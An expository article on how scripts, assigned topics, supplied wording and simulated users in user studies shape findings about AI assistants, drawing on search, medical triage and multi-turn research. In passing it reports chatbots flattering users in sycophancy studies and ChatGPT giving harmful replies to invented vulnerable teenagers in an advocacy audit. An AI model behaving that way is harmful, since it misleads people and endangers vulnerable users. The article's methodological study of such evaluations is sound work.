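# How scripted prompts, schedules and instructions in user studies affect findings about AI assistants

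## What researchers fix in a user study and why it matters

In a user study of an AI assistant, researchers recruit people to use the assistant and record what it does and how the people fare. These studies test whether chatbots flatter their users, shift their opinions, help with their work or leave them lonelier. Researchers often fix part of the conversation in advance, such as the words a participant types, a situation to imagine, the topic or how long it lasts. Anything they fix in advance is a script, whether it specifies the exact wording or only the topic.

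Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT in which some participants received a new sentence each day, with the instruction "Please start by repeating the prompt above to the chatbot." One sentence was "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life." Because the researchers wrote the opening message, the chatbot received the same request whether the participant who sent it felt grateful, felt bored or wanted help with something else. Participants could change the subject afterwards.

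### Degrees of control

The strictest scripts fix exact words. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) wrote in advance the questions their chatbot would ask and the decision they would lead up to, which left participants little to do but answer. As an attention check, participants had to answer one question by typing only "I don't know".

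Some studies control the opening message less strictly, supplying one that participants may edit. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment on how flattering chatbots affect people's choices, gave participants a default first message. So did *DeliberationBench* (2026), which measures how far language models move people's views. Its message began by telling the chatbot that the user was taking part in a survey. Few people start a conversation that way at home, and a participant in a hurry will presumably leave the message unchanged.

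In a role-played scenario, the researcher describes a situation and asks participants to treat it as their own, but lets them choose their words. *The IIR evaluation model* (Borlund, 2003) gives an example from tests of search systems, in which participants are told that they are about to graduate, will be looking for a job in industry, and want to know what qualifications employers will expect. Two people given this scenario can type quite different things, and neither needs to be looking for a job in real life.

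Researchers can also assign a topic without inventing a situation around it. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of human-like behavior in chatbots, each participant was randomly given one of eight subjects. In the opinion study of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which concerns flattering AI, participants discussed three topics and had to respond "naturally and honestly". The guidelines also included some coaching in how to discuss the topics, suggesting that participants might challenge a point or bring in a new idea and requiring them to say where they stood before ending. *Watching AI Think* (2026) was less prescriptive. Participants had one conversation about a habit and one about feelings, and brought a problem of their own to each.

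Researchers can also fix the amount of use, or dose, and let participants choose their own words. Participants in the human-likeness study had to talk for ten to twenty minutes, and the button that opened the closing survey stayed disabled until enough time had passed. Chats in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* lasted two and a half to four minutes. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* set a minimum of four turns and asked people to finish within about six or seven. A four-minute chat will rarely show a behavior that tends to appear late in long conversations.

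Participants given open instructions choose nearly everything except whether to have the conversation. Fang and colleagues told one group to begin with any topic, but those participants still opened ChatGPT because of a survey instruction and had to stay for five minutes. This was assigned use, meaning use whose topic, amount, mode or timing the researcher sets.

In natural use, people turn to an assistant for their own reasons, in their own words and at times they choose. Researchers observe it mostly through platform logs, which record users' conversations with a product. Ordering studies by how much they control is rough, since a study can set strict time limits but let participants word their own prompts.

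### Why researchers script, and what natural data lack

Researchers script user studies mainly so that they can compare groups. Pilli and Nallur tested whether a chatbot could trigger status quo bias, people's tendency to keep an existing arrangement. They asked participants to divide a road-safety budget between two programs. When the chatbot presented a 60/40 split as the current one, 51% of 51 people chose it. When it presented an even split as the current one, 14% of 73 people chose 60/40. The surrounding dialogue followed the same script for both groups, so Pilli and Nallur can attribute the gap to the framing. If participants had chatted freely before deciding, the groups would have differed in many other ways too. The researchers acknowledge that this control ruled out open-ended dialogue, and that moving from questions about topics such as music to a budget decision made the exchange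 less natural.

When researchers script a factual question, they can also check the assistant's reply against a known answer and see whether the participant noticed an error. If a user asks which of two apartments to rent, there may be no known answer to check the reply against.

Assigning topics also makes rare cases easier to study. If three conversations in a hundred are emotional, a researcher who wants to examine three hundred emotional ones would have to collect about ten thousand conversations, or could recruit three hundred people and assign them the topic.

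Consent is also easier when researchers know the topic beforehand, because they can put it on the information sheet and nobody has to disclose a real divorce or a real debt. Pilli and Nallur's participants read an information sheet and then had to tick a box that the researchers had deliberately left empty. People who use a commercial product write for their own purposes, often about other people. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) observe that companies rarely publish logs of this kind, partly to protect customers' privacy and partly because the logs are worth money. OpenAI reports only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons from its users' private conversations.

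A researcher with full access to logs would still miss a good deal. Logs record the messages people sent but little of how they drafted, revised and hesitated over them. Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *HARP* with a research platform that records pauses and deletions while participants talk to a live model in a mock scenario. Logs also don't record what the person was trying to get done. He and Yilmaz met this problem in web search, where analysts have to make strong assumptions to infer a task from a string of queries, so they logged people's browsing for five days and asked them to label it themselves. Logs on their own also have no comparison group, and they seldom show how the user was doing a month later. The product can also change during data collection, and Zhu and colleagues list model updates and random variation in replies among the obstacles to isolating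 any single cause.

Researchers have many reasons to control study conditions, so controlled studies tend to outnumber other kinds. In the related field of robots that run on language models, the review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) counted 58 papers with laboratory experiments and 17 with field deployments.

### Ecological validity

Scripting puts at risk what is usually called ecological validity, the extent to which a finding holds in the naturally occurring situations that researchers mean it to describe. De Vries and colleagues treat it as a special case of external validity, which is whether a conclusion holds outside the study that produced it. Two years before ChatGPT, they criticized the datasets that researchers used to train and test "language user interfaces", systems such as Siri that carry out tasks on spoken or typed requests. In their ideal procedure,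 researchers start with people who would benefit from the system, collect their conversations with a human "wizard" who stands in for the machine, train a model on those conversations, and let people of the same kind judge the result.

They list five departures from this ideal. The first is synthetic language, sentences that a program assembles from rules; one such project had a vocabulary of a few dozen words. The second is artificial tasks, such as a guessing game in which the user finds a hidden object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions. The third is working with people who would never use the system. One team built a well-known dataset of questions about images partly with blind users in mind, but collected the questions from sighted workers, who were told to stump a smart robot. When another team gathered questions from blind people, the questions were conversational and sometimes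 incomplete, 21% of them required reading text in the picture, and existing models performed poorly on them. The fourth departure is scripts and priming. The fifth is allowing only one question per user, although in one small set of conversations with a database, 36% of questions depended on what had come before.

De Vries and colleagues' main example of scripting is MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about booking hotels, restaurants and trains in which each user followed written directions. They find that the scripts made the dialogues less varied and the wording less natural. If the first choice of hotel is unavailable, the script supplies an alternative that works, so no search takes more than two attempts, and no user reconsiders the restaurant after seeing the train times. One user who was told to find Chinese food in the south of a city wrote "I need a place to dine at in the south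 that serves chinese", where most people would type "Chinese restaurant". Another copied a machine-made sentence with its grammatical errors intact. These examples are convincing illustrations, but de Vries and colleagues picked them to show each fault, and they say that several faults often occur together and are hard to disentangle, so the paper doesn't measure how much harm a script does by itself.

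Even a sample with perfect demographics can behave differently in an experiment than in everyday life. For this reason, *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of experiments with invented user profiles, recommends judging the representativeness of the people separately from ecological validity.

The term "ecological validity" has a muddled history. The encyclopedia OECS traces it to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it for the relation between the information reaching a person's senses and the things in the world behind it. In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) criticize the later habit of setting "the lab" against "the real world". They would rather researchers name the particular context they care about than call for experiments that are more ecologically valid in general. This is sound advice for studies of AI assistants, because a finding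 may hold for a tired teenager on a phone late at night but not for an accountant working in a spreadsheet, even though both are in the real world.

### Assigned and self-chosen web searches

Web search researchers tested the effect of assigning tasks well before chatbots were common. In *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks* (2007), Google researchers Russell and Grimes reported on 401 people who searched from their usual surroundings, typically at home. Some tasks were assigned and precise, such as imagining they had just moved and finding the street address of the Stop N Shop grocery store nearest to a given zip code. For others, participants had to think of something they wanted to find and write it down.

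| Average per session | Own task | Assigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Different queries | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

People spent nearly twice as long on their own tasks as on assigned ones and typed fewer queries. They kept returning to the same page of results and browsing further from there. Russell and Grimes suggest that people cared more about the answers to their own questions, and that the assigned questions contained search terms and made it clear when to stop. For example, one person's own goal was to "find a leather jacket", while an assigned task was to find a man's watch, as a gift, for less than $200. A researcher who used only assigned tasks would have underestimated the time people spend and overestimated how many queries they type, so no single correction would fix both estimates.

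Some of the gap may come from the kind of search, since the self-chosen tasks were general web searches while the assigned ones asked for local information, products or images. However, all three kinds of assigned task were shorter on average than the self-chosen tasks. A second limitation is that the self-chosen tasks were not quite natural use, since people came up with them on request. Russell and Grimes still saw a use for assigned tasks in testing particular features, but recommended including people's own tasks whenever the aim is to understand a whole session.

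Borlund, by contrast, concluded that simulated information needs can stand in for real ones. She gave every participant the same simulated work task situation, a short cover story like the one about the graduate looking for a job, and each worked out from it what to look for. Sharing the story kept the test comparable. Participants also searched for things they really needed to know, and statistical tests showed no difference in how they treated the two kinds of need. Her conclusion is somewhat stronger than this evidence, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The stories also had to suit the participants. The one that worked best was one they could relate to, although a very interesting topic could partly make up for a remote situation.

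The two findings can be reconciled. Participants told to find one store's address have nothing to interpret, while those given a cover story must decide what would count as a good answer. Much of the distortion that Russell and Grimes measured may have come from the precision of their questions, and less from the fact that the tasks were assigned. But this is reassuring only for studies with carefully written scenarios. *A study of the use of simulated work task situations* (Borlund, 2016) reviewed 67 publications that used the method and found a lack of tailoring to the participants and neglect of the requirement to include their own needs. A project at the University of North Carolina (UNC) began collecting the tasks from published search experiments out of a related concern that a result may be valid for the tasks in the study, but nobody knows which other tasks it extends to.

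### What a script can distort

A script can distort measurements of what the assistant does, what happens to the user, or both. Fang and colleagues measured both, using automated classifiers for the chatbot's messages and questionnaires for participants' loneliness and dependence. In a fresh conversation, a model's first reply depends on the text it receives, not on why the person sent it. If a thousand participants recite the sentence about gratitude, the thousand first replies are a fair sample of how that version of ChatGPT answers it. But whether the exercise does participants any good may well depend on whether they wanted to do it. From the second message on, motivation can affect the model's replies too, because a bored participant is likely to write shorter, flatter messages.

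For the assistant's side, a little arithmetic shows where the trouble enters. Call the share of conversations in which an assistant shows some behavior its behavior rate, R. Then

R = Σ p(x) · b(x)

where p(x) is the share of conversations of type x, b(x) is the chance of the behavior in a conversation of that type, and the sum runs over all types. Take invented figures. An assistant shows a behavior in 40% of emotional conversations and 2% of all others. If 3% of conversations are emotional, R is 0.03 × 0.40 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 3.1%. If a researcher assigns emotional topics to a third of participants, R comes to about 14.7%. The assistant is identical in both cases. The rate is nearly five times as high because the researcher changed the mix.

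Researchers who know the natural mix can correct that error by measuring b(x) for each type in the study and weighting it by the p(x) found in platform logs. This correction fails if the script has also changed b(x). Suppose recited emotional openings elicit the behavior 20% of the time, while openings from people who are really upset elicit it 40% of the time. The reweighted estimate is then about 2.5% when the true rate is 3.1%, and nothing in the study's own data reveals the gap. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a paper on testing predictive models, describes the same limit in general terms. Weighting by known user attributes reproduces a new mix of users, but not a change in how otherwise similar users behave.

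Failure rates also vary in natural conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study of ChatGPT traffic, found that misbehavior rates often changed more while one model was in service than when the next model replaced it, though updates to the product's standing instructions make that comparison less clear. OpenAI has also checked how well rates on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, predict the rates among its own users. Across kinds of failure whose frequencies spanned four orders of magnitude, 95% of the predictions fell within about a factor of eleven of the true figure. Predictions with that margin of error can distinguish a failure that occurs once in a hundred conversations from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand, but they can't reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 5%.

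Whether a scripted estimate is wrong depends on the question. The 14.7% above is a poor estimate of how often the behavior happens in ordinary use, but it may be a good basis for comparing two models that went through the same script. A model that shows the behavior less often in every type of conversation will have the lower overall rate under any mix. Otherwise, the comparison depends on the mix. For example, a second model might show the behavior in 30% of emotional conversations and 4% of others. Its rate in the scripted study would be 12.7%, lower than the first model's 14.7%. Among ordinary users, with 3% of conversations emotional, its rate would be higher, at 4.8% against 3.1%. The second model has the lower rate only when more than one in six conversations are emotional. Researchers who report the rate for each type of conversation, as well as the total, let readers work out which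 model is better for their own mix.

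## Supplied wording compared with participants' own words

Participants who read a task description before they chat tend to repeat parts of it in what they type. The MultiWOZ user's awkward request for Chinese food, for instance, followed the wording of a task card. De Vries and colleagues found looser copying in CoSQL, a collection of conversations with a database. The CoSQL researchers told users to explore the data but also showed them a sample question. One user, who had seen a question about the earliest date of any claim, asked for the dates of the claims, then the date of the earliest one, then its day of the week and its ID number. Someone curious about the database would probably have asked questions less closely tied to the sample.

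Copying changes what the model receives. The card's writer has already chosen which facts the request needs, so a user who works through the card will eventually supply all of them. The card also spells out what people usually leave to context. De Vries and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Carbonell of people typing to a simulated sales assistant, in which one customer asked for the largest disk drive under $40,000 and then typed "The largest under $50 000?" People tend to write such fragments even when told to make each request stand alone. Participants who share a card also send much the same message, so researchers learn little from a hundred conversations based on one card about how the model handles other requests.

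Supplied wording probably does little damage in a restaurant booking task. A stilted request for Chinese food is still easy to understand, and the user knows what they want to eat. Patients have a harder task because they often don't know which of their symptoms matter.

### Doctors' descriptions and participants' descriptions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave language models the same medical cases both as full descriptions and through conversations with members of the public who had read those descriptions. Three doctors revised ten scenarios about common illnesses until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old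 student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history and included irrelevant facts, so participants had to decide what to mention.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and paid them £2.25 each. They randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. After each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Nobody completed more than two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

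| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers from the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when they had the full text. When they had only participants' messages, the average fell 26 points to about 69%. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between participants reading the conversation and writing down their answer.

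Participants' choice of words can explain much of the 26 points but not easily the 34, since by then the model had already mentioned the right condition. Missing symptoms may not explain all of the 26 points. The researchers asked the models directly to name conditions, whereas a participant might ask only whether to see a doctor, which calls for a different kind of answer.

Participants' difficulty in picking out the correct suggestions fairly clearly explains the loss after the model's reply. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions. The control group, which had no assigned model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. On the course of action, the models scored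 56.3% alone, while their users scored under 44.2% and were statistically indistinguishable from the control group.

The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what participants had left out. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be from 36% to 70%.

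Small omissions could change the advice participants received. Two participants described the cinema headache to GPT-4o in similar terms. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the pain had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care, which was correct, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A study that pasted in the doctors' text would have missed this problem, because that text mentions the sudden onset.

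Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper kinds of test would have predicted these results. One used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the matching scenario right. This mismatch is unsurprising, because the examiner who writes a licensing question has already selected the relevant findings, much as whoever writes a task card does.

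For the other test, the researchers replaced participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge and describe the symptoms in plain language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. People were only slightly better at choosing a course of action in scenarios that were easier for simulated patients, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. The instruction to use plain language evidently didn't make GPT-4o omit details as people do.

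### People describing their own symptoms

The participants in this experiment chose their own words, but they were role-playing a scenario rather than describing their own symptoms. They had the facts in writing and didn't feel the pain or fear of being ill. Bean and colleagues chose written cases to limit the risk to participants, and they acknowledge that this removed the urgency and stress of a real illness.

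Real patients might do better or worse. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts and can answer questions the scenario didn't cover. They also have a stronger reason to get the answer right than a payment of £2.25. But they have no ready-made summary of their illness. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a vague or misframed worry and a description that a doctor can use the "preformulation gap". On this view, the scenario texts in Bean's experiment had already closed much of the gap, and people with real symptoms might give a model even less information. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. That is good evidence that a skilled interview is valuable, but it doesn't show how much patients would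 leave out if they were typing to a chatbot by themselves.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) asked 100 patients with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic to describe their own complaints to AMIE. AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, questions patients much as a doctor would and then offers a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors established the final diagnosis from the patient's records. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 88 of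 98 cases.

This 90% describes AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, while the 34.5% from Bean's experiment describes what participants concluded, so the two are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison is with the 66% to 73% of conversations in which Bean's models mentioned a relevant condition. AMIE also had more chances to be right, with up to seven candidates on its list against an average of 2.21 in Bean's conversations. When Brodeur and colleagues counted only the first three candidates, AMIE's score was 75%. But its test was stricter, because AMIE had to match one final diagnosis, while Bean's models could match any condition on a combined list from four doctors.

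AMIE probably did somewhat better, but nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from patients having real symptoms. AMIE was a newer system, and it also led the interview, which may matter more. The patients and the setting were also unusual. Patients had already contacted a clinic about a single, non-emergency complaint, they had to use a computer rather than a phone, and a doctor watched every conversation over a shared screen. The researchers excluded two people partway through, one for a reason related to pregnancy and the other for a reason related to mental health. In both cases, the complaint on the chart differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. Two cases prove little, but they are examples of the gap that *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes. A researcher who built a scenario from either chart would have written about the wrong problem.

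*More than Decision Support* (2026) came closer to natural use by following 25 people in China for four weeks as they used chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek during their own medical care. All of them had a current health concern, expected several medical visits that month and had used chatbots for health or well-being before. A group this small and experienced can show what patients use chatbots for, but it can't provide an accuracy rate to compare with Bean's.

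The models in Bean's experiment are now old. The researchers expected newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but didn't know whether users would benefit. AMIE's results give some reason for optimism about the information that patients leave out, because a system that asks good questions can recover it. But Brodeur and colleagues didn't test whether patients could pick the correct diagnosis from the list, so their results don't address the 34 points that Bean's participants lost after the model had mentioned the right condition.

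### The same facts in a patient's words

Participants in Bean's experiment left out some facts and phrased the rest in their own words. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the phrasing separately. They started from a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That study used written cases with exact symptom durations, organized histories and, in half the cases, test results. Its prompts also told the model to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions.

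Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the 60 cases as a patient might put them, aiming not to add or remove any facts. A doctor who checked the rewrites found that eight changed the content or the apparent urgency. One added "I don't have labs", and four softened the signs of urgency. The researchers replaced all eight and gave the original and rewritten cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked for either a letter or an answer in ordinary prose.

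| Answers within the accepted range | Letter | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

With the facts held constant, the patient's wording raised accuracy by about three points when the model chose a lettered answer and lowered it by about two when the model wrote prose. Both changes are much smaller than the 26-point difference in Bean's experiment. The comparison is loose because the cases and models differ, but it suggests that leaving out information reduces an assistant's accuracy more than phrasing does.

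An earlier experiment by the same group seemed to favor natural wording more strongly. Five models scored 70.1% on patient-style messages and 63.6% under the exam-style rules. But the natural version also dropped the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and the requirement to answer with a letter, and some of its messages left out measurements. The researchers have since withdrawn their general claim that natural interaction "rescues" performance. Their two experiments show why studies should avoid changing the wording and other conditions at the same time.

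Answer format mattered most in the four clear emergencies that the 51.6% is based on. The models appeared to underestimate the urgency in 17% of answers to the original prompts. When the prompts used the patient's wording, this rose to 21% for letter answers and 50% for prose answers. All the prose answers in that 50% were scored as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", although they typically told the patient to get seen the same day and to go to an emergency department under stated conditions. One might, for example, tell a patient with diabetes to check their blood sugar and go to hospital if it was high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers gave advice that depended on something the patient could check or report, and 37% asked at least one question.

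These replies call for an answer from the patient, but a study that supplies one complete message and scores the first reply ends the exchange before the patient can give one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concede that their own natural condition does this too.

### The same task in one message or several

In most conversations people add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects a model's answers. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, covering programming, database queries, arithmetic and other tasks, and split each into pieces that together carried the same information. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the opening message asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the melting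 may come up last. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

The researchers ran each task in three ways: the original instruction in one message, the instruction split into pieces and listed in one message, and one piece per message. In the third, GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to suit the conversation. Across 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39% when the pieces arrived over several messages. When the pieces were listed in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance. Most of the drop therefore comes from spreading the information out, and little of it from the rewording or any facts lost in the splitting.

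The researchers also ran each task ten times in each form, which let them separate a model's ability from its consistency. If S is the set of scores from the repeated runs of one task, they define

aptitude A = 90th percentile of S

unreliability U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

A model that scores 90 in its good runs and 40 in its bad ones has an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 50. When the information came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied much more between runs. Two participants in a user study can therefore supply the same facts and get answers of very different quality, and a researcher needs more conversations to detect a given effect.

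Laban and colleagues trace the problem partly to models that answer too early. These models fill the gaps with assumptions, then build on their own mistaken answers when they receive the missing facts. Bean's team saw something similar in two of the 30 conversations they read, where the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details.

The simulated user reveals one fact at a time, which is itself an extreme script. The researchers admit that this can seem adversarial, so they varied the number of pieces from one to eight for 31 of the instructions and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable with only two. They also argue that their figures probably understate the problem, because their simulated users never go off topic and always eventually supply everything the model needs. That seems plausible for the average user, but some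 people put everything into their first message, and they would see almost no loss.

Results with newer models are mixed. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026). In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained several small models to handle information that arrives in pieces, and these models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The loss therefore depends on how developers train a model, and a figure from one generation of models may not apply to the next.

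Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a smaller loss in a different setting. They tested ten models that look up documents before answering, on 750 factual questions that require several linked pieces of evidence. Spreading a question over a conversation lowered the score by 11.7% on average. Gemma-4-31B lost less than one point out of 100, though its answers became less consistent.

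Handa and Azad also used the intermediate condition in which one message contains all the pieces, and the rewording lowered scores far more than it had in Laban's experiment. Averaged over their seven search methods, it reduced the score by about 5.8 points, and spreading the pieces over several messages raised it again by about 0.6. For a method that matches keywords, the rewording alone reduced the score by almost a third. Methods that first use a language model to pick out the names and key terms lost much less.

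When an assistant searches for information, the user's message also serves as the search query, so a model can interpret an oddly worded request correctly and still receive the wrong documents. The scoring somewhat favored conversations, because it counted the best answer at any point and a longer exchange gives a model more attempts. Even so, the results suggest that supplied wording may distort a study more when the assistant searches for information than when it answers from memory.

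### Collecting people's own wording

The obvious remedy is to use messages people wrote for their own purposes, by recruiting people with a real need or sampling prompts from platform logs. De Vries and colleagues suggest using natural data for testing first. Natural conversations are expensive to collect, but testing requires far fewer of them than training does, and developers can keep training on artificial data as long as they check the result against real requests.

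*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) is a set of test conversations built from real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on patients' opening questions and 59.0 on their next ones. GPT-4o fell less, from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17 points to about 9. Testing only opening questions would have overstated the newer model's advantage. But the follow-ups may have been harder questions. Laban and colleagues could attribute the drop they found to the conversation because they also tested the same information in one message, a comparison that *ThReadMed-QA* lacks.

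Recorded follow-ups also may not fit a new model's replies, because each was written in response to what an earlier model said. The new model may have already answered the follow-up question or asked one of its own. Researchers can avoid this only by including a live person or a stand-in in the conversation. For medical tests, Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance and let the model ask for them. The answers are still scripted, but the test no longer penalizes a model for asking questions.

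Natural wording also makes it harder to know the right answer. In Bean's experiment, doctors agreed on the answers beforehand. Brodeur and colleagues had to wait eight weeks and have three doctors read each patient's records, and no diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. They also needed a doctor to supervise each conversation, and they raised the payment from $25 to $50 midway because recruitment was slow. Every patient had a different complaint and described it differently, so comparing two systems would take many more patients than it would with the same ten scenarios throughout.

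Researchers can recover some of this control by adding supplied wording as a comparison. In an experiment like Bean's, they could ask half the participants to describe the scenario in their own words and the other half to paste in the full text. The difference in errors between the two groups would measure how much participants' own descriptions worsen the results, and any errors in the second group would come from how people use the reply. With real patients, a doctor could interview each person after the chat and write a full account of the same complaint, which the researchers would give to the same model. This would take a doctor's time for every case, and the account would include only what the doctor thought to ask about.

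## When a researcher or a program plays the user

The participants in Bean's experiment weren't ill, but they decided for themselves what to type and how to interpret the reply. Many tests of assistants have no participants at all. In some, a researcher writes to the assistant under an invented identity. In others, researchers use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the human. Either way, nobody in the conversation needs anything from the assistant, so these tests can measure what the assistant does but not what happens to a user. The researchers or their model also make every choice a user would make, including how much to reveal and when to give up.

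### Audits with invented teenagers

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published an audit of how ChatGPT answers vulnerable teenagers. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, whom they based on existing studies of severe harms that teenagers face online. Bridget is depressed and has suicidal thoughts, Sophie is fixated on losing weight, and Brad wants to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each teenager and ran each set 20 times through the API, the connection programmers use to reach a model directly, collecting 1,200 replies. According to Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the audit, 638 of the replies (53%) were harmful. The prompts about eating disorders had the highest rate, at 66%.

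The 1,200 replies came from only 60 prompts, each repeated 20 times. The repetition shows fairly well how often ChatGPT fails on those prompts, but not how often it fails on prompts the researchers didn't write. The overall share of harmful replies also depends heavily on which prompts they chose. Each invented teenager accounts for 400 replies, so without Sophie the harmful share would have been about 47%. If all three teenagers had also asked 20 harmless homework questions each, it would have been about 27%, with no change in ChatGPT. In terms of the behavior-rate formula, the audit estimates the chance of failure for some types of message, but not how common those types are. It is good evidence that ChatGPT could give a harmful answer to a request of this kind, which even one such reply would have established, but 53% is not an estimate of how often teenagers receive harmful answers.

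Torney points out in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that tests run through the API also tend to miss the safety filters, crisis procedures and parental controls that surround a model in the finished product. Torney leads AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The institute's own testers open accounts with a set age and hold the conversations themselves.

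The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that its researchers draw up a test plan from expert advice, existing benchmarks and examples of real conversations between children, then play a range of teenagers, "from curious to vulnerable to provocative". They require a product to respond correctly to clear disclosures of a crisis at least 95% of the time. They used this method to test ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings and safeguards that OpenAI introduced on August 18, 2026. They had already run a full set of prompts in July and early August, so after the launch they sent the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports on more than 4,000 prompts.

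Clinical reviewers marked the prompts that called for a crisis resource. Fowler (2026), a member of the institute, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that 33% of replies to those prompts named a hotline before the launch and 23% did after it. The share that pointed to a specific health professional fell ten points to 58%, although ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. By the institute's count, the new version missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. The institute evidently counted other kinds of referral too, since 77% of replies named no hotline.

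OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company also said that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18 over the same period. Fried gives no figures, and the two findings may be compatible. Suppose that teenagers sent 1,000 messages calling for a hotline in July and ChatGPT named one in 33% of its replies, or 330 times. If they sent 2,000 in September and ChatGPT named one in 23% of its replies, the total would rise to 460. ChatGPT may also have improved on the messages teenagers really send while getting worse on the ones the testers wrote. OpenAI would have to publish the share of crisis messages that received a hotline, and its definition of a crisis message, to settle the matter.

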